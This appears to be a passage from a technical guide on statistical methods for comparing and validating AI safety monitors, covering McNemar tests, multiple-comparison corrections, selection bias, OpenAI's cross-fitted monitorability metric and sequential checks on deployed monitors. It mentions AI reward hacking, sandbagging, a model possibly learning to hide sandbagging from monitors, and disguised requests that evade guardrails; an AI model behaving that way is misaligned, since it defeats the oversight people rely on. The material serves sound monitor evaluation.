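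The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5%, the exact test had a false-finding rate that averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false-finding rate isn't guaranteed to stay within 5%, but it never exceeded 5% in any of their scenarios. For the two monitors, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.0038 instead of 0.0055.

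### Related transcripts and matched false-positive rates

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026), which uses the test to compare ways of training agents, notes that repeated runs of one task break this assumption. This invalidates the p-value but not the measured difference. If the 200 transcripts were four runs of each of 50 tasks and the design effect for the difference were 2, the p-value would be about 0.04.

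The test also takes both thresholds as given, but a fair comparison requires the same false-positive rate. A paired bootstrap can ensure this:

1. Draw harmful and benign test sessions at random with replacement, taking whole tasks at a time.
2. Set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of the benign sessions drawn.
3. Calculate both recalls on the same drawn harmful sessions and record the difference.
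4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Each round of resampling sets the thresholds again, so the interval includes the uncertainty about where to set them. With only 100 benign sessions, a 1% threshold depends on a single high score, and resampling estimates that uncertainty poorly.

*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), a study of group decisions by language models, also calculates a p-value from a paired bootstrap. It finds the share of rounds in which the difference is zero or negative and the share in which it is zero or positive, then doubles the smaller share. For example, if the new monitor fails to beat the old one in 60 of 10,000 rounds, the p-value is 0.012.

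Prompted monitors sometimes return no usable verdict, and studies handle these cases differently. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests monitors that look for false steps in a model's reasoning, compares two conditions only on texts where the monitor gave a valid verdict in both. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* counts an invalid answer as wrong. When a monitor in use returns no verdict, the session usually goes unflagged, so an evaluator should count it as a miss. Dropping such sessions would favour a monitor that gives no verdict on long transcripts.

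### Power and the non-inferiority margin

Power is the probability that a test finds a difference of a given size if it exists. By convention, researchers aim for 80%. When each monitor judges each transcript once, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, D is the share of transcripts on which the monitors disagree, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. With D at 24%, as in the example, a developer needs 181 transcripts to detect a 10-point difference, 746 for 5 points and about 2,090 for 3 points.

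A test on a small group of transcripts often has little chance of finding a significant difference. Even if every disagreement favours the new monitor, the exact test needs at least six disagreements for a p-value below 5%, since five give 0.0625. A test on ten sabotage transcripts can therefore detect only a very large difference, such as one monitor catching nine and the other catching one. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a study of disagreement between human labellers, follows the useful rule of drawing a conclusion from a test only if its power to detect a meaningful effect is at least 80%.

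A developer who wants to replace an expensive monitor with a cheaper one needs to show only that the cheaper one is not worse by more than an agreed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points of recall. The expensive monitor catches 160 of 200 transcripts and the cheaper one catches 158, with 15 caught only by the expensive monitor and 13 only by the cheaper one. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.2 points worse to 4.2 points better. Because the interval extends past 5 points worse, the cheaper monitor has not been shown to be non-inferior. With 400 transcripts and the same rates, the lower end of the interval would be 4.7 points worse, which is within the margin.

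The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results, and should base it on the harm the extra misses would cause. To claim that two monitors perform equally, the developer has to show that the interval for their difference lies within a margin on both sides of zero. A non-significant difference is not enough to support that claim, as with the extra refusals from the Constitutional Classifiers. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, tested a score for hidden reasoning on simple questions that need no intermediate steps. After they adjusted for answer length, the score was not significantly above zero in seven of eight checks, but each check had only 50 questions, so some of the true values could still have been above zero.

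### Two error rates for many tests

Suppose a developer runs 20 comparisons between monitors that do not differ, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks has the same probability of raising at least one in a benign session. With four tests, the probability is 19%. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* gives this figure for medical trials that compare several treatments. Comparisons on the same transcripts are usually correlated, which tends to lower the probability of at least one false finding. On average, one in 20 comparisons still produces a false finding, but false findings are more likely to occur together.

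The family of comparisons is the set of tests over which the developer wants to limit errors. Let R be the number of findings in the family and V the number of those that are false. Two error rates are in common use:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1.
- The false discovery rate is the average of V / R, counting the ratio as zero when there are no findings.

If no monitors differ, every finding is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the false discovery rate can be much lower. If two of a study's 40 findings are false, only 5% of its findings are false, but the study still counts as a failure under the family-wise rate because at least one finding is false.

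### Four procedures

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. With ten tests and a 5% level, a p-value has to be at most 0.005 to count as significant. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, give a short proof that this keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. If m₀ of the hypotheses of no difference are true, each of those has a probability of at most 0.05 / m of producing a false finding, so the probability that any of them does is at most m₀ × 0.05 / m. This cannot exceed 5% because m₀ is at most m. The proof does not require the tests to be independent. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests language models as judges of other models' reasoning, uses the correction with McNemar's test.

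Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, and sometimes more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. When it reaches the first true null hypothesis, at least m₀ hypotheses remain, so the limit is at most 0.05 / m₀. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value within that limit is at most 5%.

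Dunnett's procedure is for comparing many monitors with one baseline. The comparisons share the baseline's results, so their errors are correlated, and accounting for that correlation gives a lower critical value than Bonferroni's. The developer divides each difference by its standard error and compares the result with the critical value for the largest of the correlated statistics, one per candidate. For ten candidates and a correlation of 0.5, this value is about 2.72, compared with 2.81 under Bonferroni. A correlation of 0.5 is reasonable if all the monitors have similar recall and agree with each other to a similar degree. Otherwise the developer can estimate the critical value by resampling.

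The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. It sorts the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / m, and declares all results up to that rank significant. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for certain kinds of positive dependence.

Suppose a developer compares ten candidate monitors with the old one on the 200 transcripts. The first candidate is the new monitor from the earlier example, and all ten have higher recall than the old monitor.

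| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, six candidates beat the old monitor at the 5% level. With Holm's correction none does, because the procedure stops at the smallest p-value, which exceeds its limit. With Benjamini–Hochberg, four do. The smallest p-value exceeds its limit there too, but the fourth-smallest is within its limit, so the three candidates with smaller p-values also count as significant.

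The first candidate is borderline. Its difference divided by the standard error under McNemar's hypothesis is 2.89, so it passes Dunnett's test. It also passes Holm's if the developer uses the mid-p value of 0.0038. A developer who chose the test after seeing these results could make the candidate pass or fail, so the analysis plan has to specify both the version of the test and the correction.

### Which guarantee suits which decision

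Controlling the family-wise error rate suits a developer who will replace the old monitor with any candidate that tests better, because a single false finding would lead to an expensive switch with no benefit. The false discovery rate is a better choice for a study that screens hundreds of probe designs to find a few worth testing again. Such a study can tolerate some false leads because the second test will expose most of them, whereas Holm's method would discard too many good designs.

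A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over the whole list of findings, so an individual finding may have less than a 95% chance of being real. Findings that barely pass the threshold are less certain than those at the top of the list. The best of many results also tends to be inflated. A developer who deploys one monitor from such a list therefore needs a fresh test of that monitor.

Some deployment rules need no correction for multiple comparisons, such as one that approves a new monitor only if it meets the non-inferiority margin on all ten attack types. If the monitor is worse than the margin on even one type, it can be approved only by passing that type's test by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the rule can also reject good monitors. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a good monitor passes all ten only 11% of the time.

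Correcting for multiple comparisons can also do harm when a test is meant to raise a warning. Suppose a new monitor catches less sabotage than the old one, with a p-value of 0.02, and does about as well on nine other types of misbehavior. Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest of the ten p-values by ten, which gives 0.2, and the developer might dismiss the drop as noise. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* uses an airport metal detector as an example of a case where missing something is dangerous and adjusting p-values can be counterproductive. The sensible response to the p-value of 0.02 is to collect more sabotage transcripts before deploying the new monitor.

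### What belongs in the family

Testing five monitors on four datasets, three attack types and two metrics gives 120 results, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would set the significance threshold for each at about 0.0004. The developer can often justify correcting for a smaller family of tests, but can also abuse this freedom. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) lists this freedom among nine reasons why the false positive rate in biology may not stay at the nominal 5%.

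*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how models come to misbehave after narrow training, gives a good working rule that tests belong in the same family if the researchers could have picked a winner from among them. A single comparison fixed in advance is not part of the family. The family therefore depends on the claim. If a developer will announce whichever of five monitors wins, all five comparisons belong in it. A claim that one monitor has higher recall averaged over three attack types requires one test, but a claim that it is better on at least one type requires three. Similarly, a developer who names recall at a 1% false-positive rate as the main measure has one test per monitor, but one who would also accept a win on AUROC has two.

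A correction for multiple comparisons does not account for researchers choosing the family of comparisons after seeing the results. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Holm's procedure to eight highlighted comparisons and discloses that its authors chose the eight once the results were available. If they chose them from a hundred possible comparisons because those eight looked interesting, the relevant family is closer to a hundred comparisons.

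Pawitan and Sjölander describe a case that the working rule does not easily settle. A trial compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, is for a measure of general functioning, and the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. The researchers then share the data for that measure with a second group that studies nothing else. The second group runs only one test, so it can claim significance on the same data. But if the first group contacted the second because the result looked good, the correction seems necessary again, and nobody may remember who raised the subject.

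The same can happen when a developer tests a monitor on ten attack types and finds an improvement only on sabotage, with a p-value of 0.007. Suppose one customer cares only about sabotage. Treating the result as a single test is defensible if that customer asked for it before anyone had seen it, but not if a salesperson chose the customer to suit the result. Pawitan and Sjölander's general advice is to treat such a discovery as provisional until another study confirms it. For a monitor, that means running one test on new sabotage transcripts, which would clearly need no correction for multiple comparisons.

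### The objection that correction hides real effects

Rothman (1990), an epidemiologist, rejected routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, arguing that fewer false findings mean more missed effects. He also pointed out that each test of a true hypothesis of no difference has a 5% risk of a false finding, whether a researcher tests one hypothesis or a billion. In his view, correction presupposes a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He thought researchers should follow up leads even if some turn out to be wrong.

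Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a test's power. With 200 transcripts, 24% disagreement and a true difference of 10 percentage points, McNemar's test has a power of about 84% at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, power falls to about 56%. A developer who plans for the correction can reach 80% power with about 306 transcripts, instead of the 181 needed for a single test. A hundred comparisons would take about 430, so the number of transcripts needed rises slowly after the first few comparisons.

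Frane replies that Bonferroni's correction and many similar methods don't assume the universal null hypothesis. They limit the family-wise error rate even when only some of the hypotheses of no difference are true, as the factor m₀ in the proof shows, so a developer can use these methods without believing that all the monitors are equal. Rothman's point about the single test is correct, but it doesn't help a developer who runs twenty tests and acts on the significant ones.

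*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* argues that correcting for multiple comparisons after the data are collected lowers power and does not separate true results from false ones. How much a stricter significance threshold helps depends on how many real differences there are, much as a monitor's precision depends on how common harm is. The next table assumes 100 comparisons with the power figures above.

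| Real differences | Limit for p | True findings | False findings | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.05 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 35% |
| 10 of 100 | 0.005 | 5.6 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 50 of 100 | 0.05 | 42 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 50 of 100 | 0.005 | 28 | 0.25 | 1% |

If half the candidates are truly better, the stricter limit loses 14 real findings to avoid about two false ones, and Rothman is right. If real improvements are rare, more than a third of the uncorrected findings are false. Genetics was in the second situation. Pawitan and Sjölander recall that researchers tested candidate genes for complex diseases for about two decades, and few findings could be replicated. When studies began to test a million genetic variants at once, the field accepted the Bonferroni limit of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Automated searches through thousands of monitor designs are probably more like genetics than epidemiology.

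### Partial pooling as an alternative

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose a different remedy, a multilevel (or hierarchical) model. Such a model treats the true differences as draws from a common distribution and moves each estimate towards the average, a step called partial pooling. If s is the standard error of each measured difference and t the spread of the true ones, then

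pooled estimate = average + t² / (t² + s²) × (measured difference − average)

Suppose a new monitor gains 2 points on average across ten attack types. The standard error for each type is 4 points, and the true gains have a standard deviation of 3. On one type the measured gain is 12 points. The shrinkage factor is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, so the pooled estimate is 2 + 0.36 × 10, or 5.6 points, with an interval from about 1 to 10 if the average and the spread are known. A Bonferroni correction would leave the estimate at 12 and widen its interval to about 1 to 23. Both intervals just exclude zero, but the pooled estimate is probably much closer to the gain the developer will see on new data.

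Partial pooling doesn't justify reporting raw differences without correction. Gelman (2008) wrote in a blog discussion that without partial pooling, "you do have to worry about these things". The method also has weaknesses for evaluating monitors. The spread between attack types is hard to estimate when there are only a few. If recall on sabotage truly dropped by 20 points while other types improved a little, the model above would estimate a drop of only about 6 points, because it treats sabotage as similar to the rest. And when ten candidates share one baseline, an unlucky result for the baseline makes all ten look better, so a simple model would wrongly estimate a general improvement.

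### Two published corrections

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for such tests and applies it to a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction over all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

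The ordinary unpaired formula gives the three gaps uncorrected p-values between about 0.017 and 0.03, so each would be significant if tested alone. The size of the family hardly affected Holm's correction. The other 33 differences are so clear that Holm's procedure finds them significant first, then multiplies the smallest of the three remaining p-values by three. Testing only the eight neighbouring gaps would have led to the same multipliers for these three. Bonferroni would have multiplied each p-value by 36 in the full family or by 8 in the smaller one.

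The missing pairing mattered more. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas reconstructed the data from total scores and tested the models as if they had answered different questions. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound on the number of gaps that are not significant. If two models' results had a correlation of even 0.3, all three gaps would be significant after Holm's correction. The reconstruction also leaves out errors that could make the gaps less significant, since related questions reduce the effective sample size and the scores may come from different test set-ups. The reanalysis shows that whether a one-point lead is significant can depend on the method of testing even with 14,000 questions, and test sets for monitors usually contain only a few hundred harmful cases.

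*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates guardrails, which are safety checks placed around a model, and corrects for multiple comparisons with unusual care. One of its topics is attacks that disguise a harmful request, for example as a piece of code to complete. Some evaluations let the guardrail read the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guardrail could do. The researchers ran exact McNemar tests on the same prompts, 100 per condition. They grouped the tests into four families in advance, one for each question, and applied Holm's procedure within each family.

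| Question | Tests | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Does reading the plain request make a defence look better? | 12 | 7 |
| Does the defence reduce successful attacks compared with no defence? | 24 | 12 |
| Which stage of one defence benefits from the plain request? | 12 | 2 |
| Do guardrails block harmless text at a different rate when it arrives as an image? | 6 | 3 |

Only three of the 12 significant benefits over no defence came from tests in which the defence read what an attacker would actually send. The correction therefore strengthened the paper's main claim, that some reported benefits come from how the defences were evaluated.

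Zhang and colleagues did not correct over all 54 tests together because their four questions do not compete with each other. That is reasonable, but the family of tests for each question has its own 5% risk, so the chance of at least one false finding in the paper could be as high as 20%. Their interpretation of one null result is weaker. A guardrail that reads both text and images showed no significant difference between the two channels on harmless prompts, and they conclude that it has no channel-specific weakness. If its verdicts differed between channels on ten of the 100 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points. An equivalence test with a stated margin would have supported the claim better.

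The researchers also point out that Holm's procedure accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Commercial models also change over time and give varying answers, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the data collection for their comparison of the two ways of testing. Across 12 differences, the median change was 3 points, but one difference fell from 23 points to 10.

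## Choosing the best variant and looking at the data repeatedly

Corrections for multiple comparisons limit how often a developer reports a difference that does not exist. They do not change the measured scores, and the score of the best of many monitors is usually too high. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. Even when the best variant is better than the rest, its score can overstate how well it performs.

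Suppose a developer builds 20 variants of a monitor, all with a true recall of exactly 70%, and tests each on its own 100 independent harmful sessions. The standard error of each measured recall is 4.6 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will have a measured recall of about 78.6% on average, 8.6 points above its true recall. In roughly 40% of such searches, that variant's 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above 70%.

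| Variants tried | Inflation with 100 sessions each | With 400 | With 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

In practice a developer runs all the variants on the same sessions, which reduces the inflation. An easy set of sessions raises every variant's score, so it does not affect which one wins. If the variants' results have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so 8.6 points become 6.1 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.7 at 0.9.

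Real differences between the variants also reduce the amount by which the winner's score overstates its true recall. If the true recalls have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner of 20 will score about 10 points above the average. Of those points, 3 are real and 7 are luck. Picking the winner is still worthwhile, but the developer should expect a gain of 3 points in use.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this inflation ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top scores on 14 public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models tied at 79.2%, which the paper corrects to 78.3%. If all 173 models had been equally good and their results independent, the inflation would have been nearly 5 points. The 0.9-point correction is still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

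Their method randomly draws about 270 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and ranks the models again on those. It records how far the new winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds its score on all 500, averages this gap over 5,000 draws, and scales the average down because smaller samples are noisier. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, so a model tuned to a benchmark would keep that advantage.

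### Where the variants are

Few developers think of themselves as having tried 100 monitors, but the number of variants is the product of many small choices.

| Choice | Variants it creates |
|---|---|
| Layer | a probe on each of several layers of the watched model |
| Prompt | different instructions for a language-model monitor |
| Seed | repeated training from different random starting points, as in the Gemini probe study |
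| Threshold | several cut-offs tried on the test data |
| Aggregation rule | the average of the token scores, the highest one, or the highest average over a short window |
| Excluded cases | with or without sessions that drew no verdict, were very long or had doubtful labels |

Eight layers, three aggregation rules and five seeds make 120 variants. If every variant had a true recall of 70% and was tested on 100 harmful sessions, the highest measured recall would be about 12 points too high with independent results, and about 5 points too high with a correlation of 0.8. A developer who retests an unchanged prompted monitor because its first score was disappointing also adds a variant.

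Published summaries often report results only for the best variants. METR (2025) describes MALT, a dataset of agent runs that includes examples of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the runs with these behaviors at a 5% false-positive rate. If METR used the same runs to choose the best monitors and to score them, these figures are somewhat too high. The size of the error would depend on how many monitors METR tried and how similar their verdicts were.

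### OpenAI's correction of its monitorability metric

Excluding cases can bias a result even with only one monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects such an error in OpenAI's own metric.

In the evaluations concerned, researchers alter a prompt, for example by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. They then check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the alteration, called the intervention, influenced the model. A problem paired with an intervention is an instance. The model attempts each instance 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Let p₁ be the share of attempts with the intervention that show the target behaviour, such as giving the hinted answer, and p₀ the share without it. Then

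total effect = p₁ − p₀

R = total effect / p₁

R is the smallest share of the target outcomes that the intervention can have caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out the full metric:

adjusted recall = the smaller of 1 and (share of target outcomes flagged / R)

g-mean² = adjusted recall × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

TNR₁ is the share of attempts the monitor doesn't flag, out of those with the intervention but without the target behaviour. TNR₀ is the same share out of all attempts without the intervention. In its simplest form, g-mean² is recall times the true negative rate, which is the square of their geometric mean. *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that g-mean² is preferable to F1 here because it separates how well the monitor works from how often the model misbehaves.

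Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 24 of 30 attempts with the hint and in 6 of 30 without it. The total effect is 0.6 and R is 0.75, so we attribute 18 of the 24 answers to the hint. If the monitor flags 15 of the 24, its adjusted recall is 15 / 18, or 83%. If it also leaves 5 of the other 6 attempts with the hint and 29 of the 30 control attempts unflagged, g-mean² is 0.75.

The adjustment gives an upper bound, because it assumes that all 15 flags fell on answers that the hint caused. If six fell on answers that the model would have given anyway, the monitor found only 9 of the 18, or 50%, which is the lower bound. Fu and colleagues derive both bounds and recommend reporting both. In one of their experiments, training a model to explain itself better raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22.

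The metric is meaningful only where the intervention has an effect, so OpenAI originally kept every instance with a positive estimated total effect. But the estimate can be positive by chance. If a behaviour occurs in 20% of attempts with or without the intervention, the estimate is positive in about 44% of instances. These instances have no effect to detect, so a good monitor flags nothing and scores zero. A single mistaken flag, however, can raise adjusted recall to 100%. With five target outcomes in one arm and four in the other, for example, R is 0.2, so flagging one of the five is enough.

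One remedy is to keep only instances with a statistically significant effect, meaning an estimated total effect more than 1.96 times its standard error. This removes most of the noise, but it inflates the remaining effects if the same attempts are used for both the filter and the estimate, because an instance with no true effect can pass only when its estimated effect is large by chance. Guan and colleagues call the instances that pass "p-hacked survivors", after the practice of searching data for a significant result. Inflated effects also inflate R, and because the metric divides by R, the monitor's recall can look lower than it is.

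OpenAI's solution is cross-fitting, which separates the decision to keep an instance from the measurement made on it:

1. Randomly split the 30 attempts in each arm into 18 and 12.
2. Apply the significance filter to the 18.
3. If the instance passes, calculate g-mean² from the 12, provided that the total effect there is also positive.
4. Average over the instances that remain.

The next table uses a mix like the one in OpenAI's simulation. In 900 of 1,000 instances, the intervention has no effect, and the behaviour occurs 20% of the time in both arms. In the other 100, the intervention raises the rate from 20% to 80%.

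| Rule | Instances without effect that remain | Their average apparent effect | Their share of all that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect in all 30 attempts | 392 | 9 points | 80% |
| Significance filter, same 30 attempts | 27 | 23 points | 21% |
| Cross-fitting | 11 | 16 points | 10% |

Cross-fitting does not remove the inflation entirely. About 27 instances without an effect pass the filter, and their average effect on the 12 fresh attempts is zero. The condition in step 3 then drops those at or below zero, so the remaining 11 again appear to have positive effects. This condition hardly matters for the 100 real effects because they are large.

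The method also misses more of the weaker effects because each part has fewer attempts. An intervention that raises a behaviour from 20% to 40% would pass the filter 29% of the time with 18 attempts per arm, compared with 42% with all 30.

The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. In its earlier paper, monitorability for sandbagging appeared to fall late in a reinforcement learning run of a frontier model, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide sandbagging from the monitor. The intervention's average effect fell towards zero over the same steps. In samples from the late steps, the researchers found many wrong answers on problems where the intervention had little effect, and these were often not the wrong answers the hint had suggested. With cross-fitting, fewer than 10% of instances were usable from about step 600 onwards, which is below OpenAI's minimum for reporting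 a score.

The old method had the same 10% minimum, but noise alone could satisfy it, since 44% of instances without an effect can show a positive estimate. Under cross-fitting, only about 1% of such instances would count. The new result doesn't establish that monitorability stayed high after step 600, because the model had largely stopped responding to the intervention and the evaluation could no longer measure monitorability. OpenAI has included the new filter in its released code and in the results it added to the system cards (the reports published with its models) for o3 and several GPT-5 models.

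Other researchers use the metric with different exclusions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) includes only cases where the intervention changes the output in at least 5% of instances. Fu and colleagues keep instances where p₁ exceeds p₀, with eight attempts per arm. At a behaviour rate of 20%, about 37% of instances without an effect would pass that filter by chance for any one model. However, Fu and colleagues score each model on the same instances before and after training, so a change in which instances are selected can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

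Researchers use g-mean² to judge whether a training method is safe. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason more briefly. On medical questions with misleading cues, one model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 under the tightest length limit. A fall like that is informative only if the cues still influenced the model's answers after this training.

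### Keeping the choice apart from the measurement

The same separation works for choosing a monitor if the developer picks the best-scoring variant on the calibration data and runs only that variant on the test set. If all 20 variants have a recall of 70%, the chosen one will score 70% on average on the test set. Fu and colleagues chose their trained models on about 10% of their source data, then evaluated each chosen model on a separate benchmark with three different monitors.

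It is hard to use the test set only once, because a developer who sees a disappointing result will want to change the monitor and test again. From then on, the test set is calibration data. Repeated adjustment can inflate the measured performance more than picking the single best variant does. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes that have no real effect, and chance moves the measured recall by about 1 point each time. The best single change will seem to add 1.9 points. If the developer keeps all ten changes that seemed to help, and their apparent gains add up, the monitor will look about 8 points better.

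A company with only 200 harmful sessions may not be able to set aside a separate test set. Nested validation uses all of them:

1. Divide the sessions into five parts, keeping related ones together.
2. Set one part aside and make every choice, from the layer to the threshold, on the other four.
3. Measure the winner on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each part and average the five results.

The winner may differ from round to round, so the average describes the procedure for choosing a monitor, not any single monitor. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, argue that this is the right thing to measure when a developer tunes prompts automatically. A company deciding whether to deploy needs to know how well the prompt returned by the search will do on new cases, rather than which prompt scored highest on the search examples.

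Zhang and colleagues' method starts after the search has ended. They freeze a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly split a separate pool of cases in two, weight the prompts by their scores on one part and evaluate them on the other. In their main experiments, the weights favor better prompts only slightly. With two prompts scoring 80% and 70%, for example, the better one gets 52.5% of the weight. The result is therefore closer to the shortlist's average performance than to that of its best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighted rule may perform differently from the single prompt that a search returns, which is what most companies would deploy.

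Writing a plan before the test limits the number of unreported variants. The plan should list the variants, the main measure, the rule for setting the threshold and the grounds for excluding a case. Choosing the best of 20 listed variants still inflates that variant's score, so the plan must also specify where the final estimate will come from.

If a developer reports the result for every variant, readers can judge how much choosing the best one inflated its score. Twenty equally good variants tested on separate sets of 100 sessions would typically range from about 61% to 79%. If a developer's 20 results spread no wider than that, they are weak evidence that any variant is better than the others, and their average predicts the chosen variant's score on new sessions better than the maximum does.

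Choosing a variant on one part of the data and scoring it on another removes only the error due to luck in the selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is highly accurate on past data and the analyst splits the samples properly, yet the option with the best predicted outcome achieves nothing. That option lies in a region where past data were scarce and the model is wrong. A similar problem arises for monitors when one language-model judge labels both parts of the data, because a monitor that misses the same cases as the judge will score well on both.

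### The reusable holdout

Developers who expect to test many versions can limit what each test reveals. Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2015, called the reusable holdout. A program holds the test set, which the developer never sees, and compares each new monitor's recall on the calibration data with its recall on the test data.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 points. If a monitor has a recall of 82% on the calibration data and 80% on the test data, the difference is within the tolerance, so the program returns 82% and the developer learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If another monitor has 90% and 79%, the difference exceeds the tolerance, so the program returns the test figure with a little random noise added, say 80%, and the developer learns that the 90% was partly luck. The program also adds noise to the tolerance so that the developer cannot work out the test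 results from many slightly different queries.

Each answer that reveals a disagreement with the calibration figure uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget runs out, the developer needs a new test set. Answers that confirm the figure use much less of the budget, so a careful developer can ask many questions.

The method loses precision because the tolerance has to be larger than ordinary sampling error. Otherwise, the program would keep reporting disagreements that are due to chance. With 100 harmful test sessions, sampling error is often 5 points or more, so the tolerance would have to be about 10 points. The program could then fail to correct the 8.6 points of inflation in the opening example. The method suits test sets with thousands of cases, which developers usually have for benign sessions but rarely for harmful ones.

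### Weekly checks on a monitor in use

Repeated testing continues after deployment. Suppose the company runs 100 new red-team sessions through its monitor every week and tests, at the 5% level, whether the monitor's miss rate has risen above 20%. If the true miss rate stays at 20% and the weekly tests are independent, the probability of at least one false warning within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the documentation for a software library that tracks AI systems in use, gives this formula and calls the practice "peeking".

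Pooling the data helps only partly. If the company runs a 5% test every week on all the sessions collected so far, successive results are closely related, but the probability of a false warning within a year is still about a third. A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests would keep that probability below 5%, but the company has to fix the number of tests in advance, and the correction doesn't cover any tests after the 52nd.

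A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each look at the data, calculated so that every one of them contains the true value with a stated joint probability, usually 95%. The company can therefore look every week and stop whenever it likes without lowering that probability.

The method works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Suppose each missed session multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5 and each caught session multiplies it by 0.875. At a miss rate of 20%, the average multiplier is

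0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

so the bets are fair and the gambler's money does not grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the money ever reaches $20, at any time, to 1 in 20. The company raises a warning when it does. If the miss rate rises to 30% at the start, this typically takes a little over 100 sessions.

With a single test planned in advance, 28 misses in the first 100 sessions would be significant at the 5% level, while the betting test requires 31. GLIDE averages over bets of many sizes because nobody knows in advance how large a deterioration will be. It raises a warning when the lower end of the interval for the average miss rate exceeds the company's limit.

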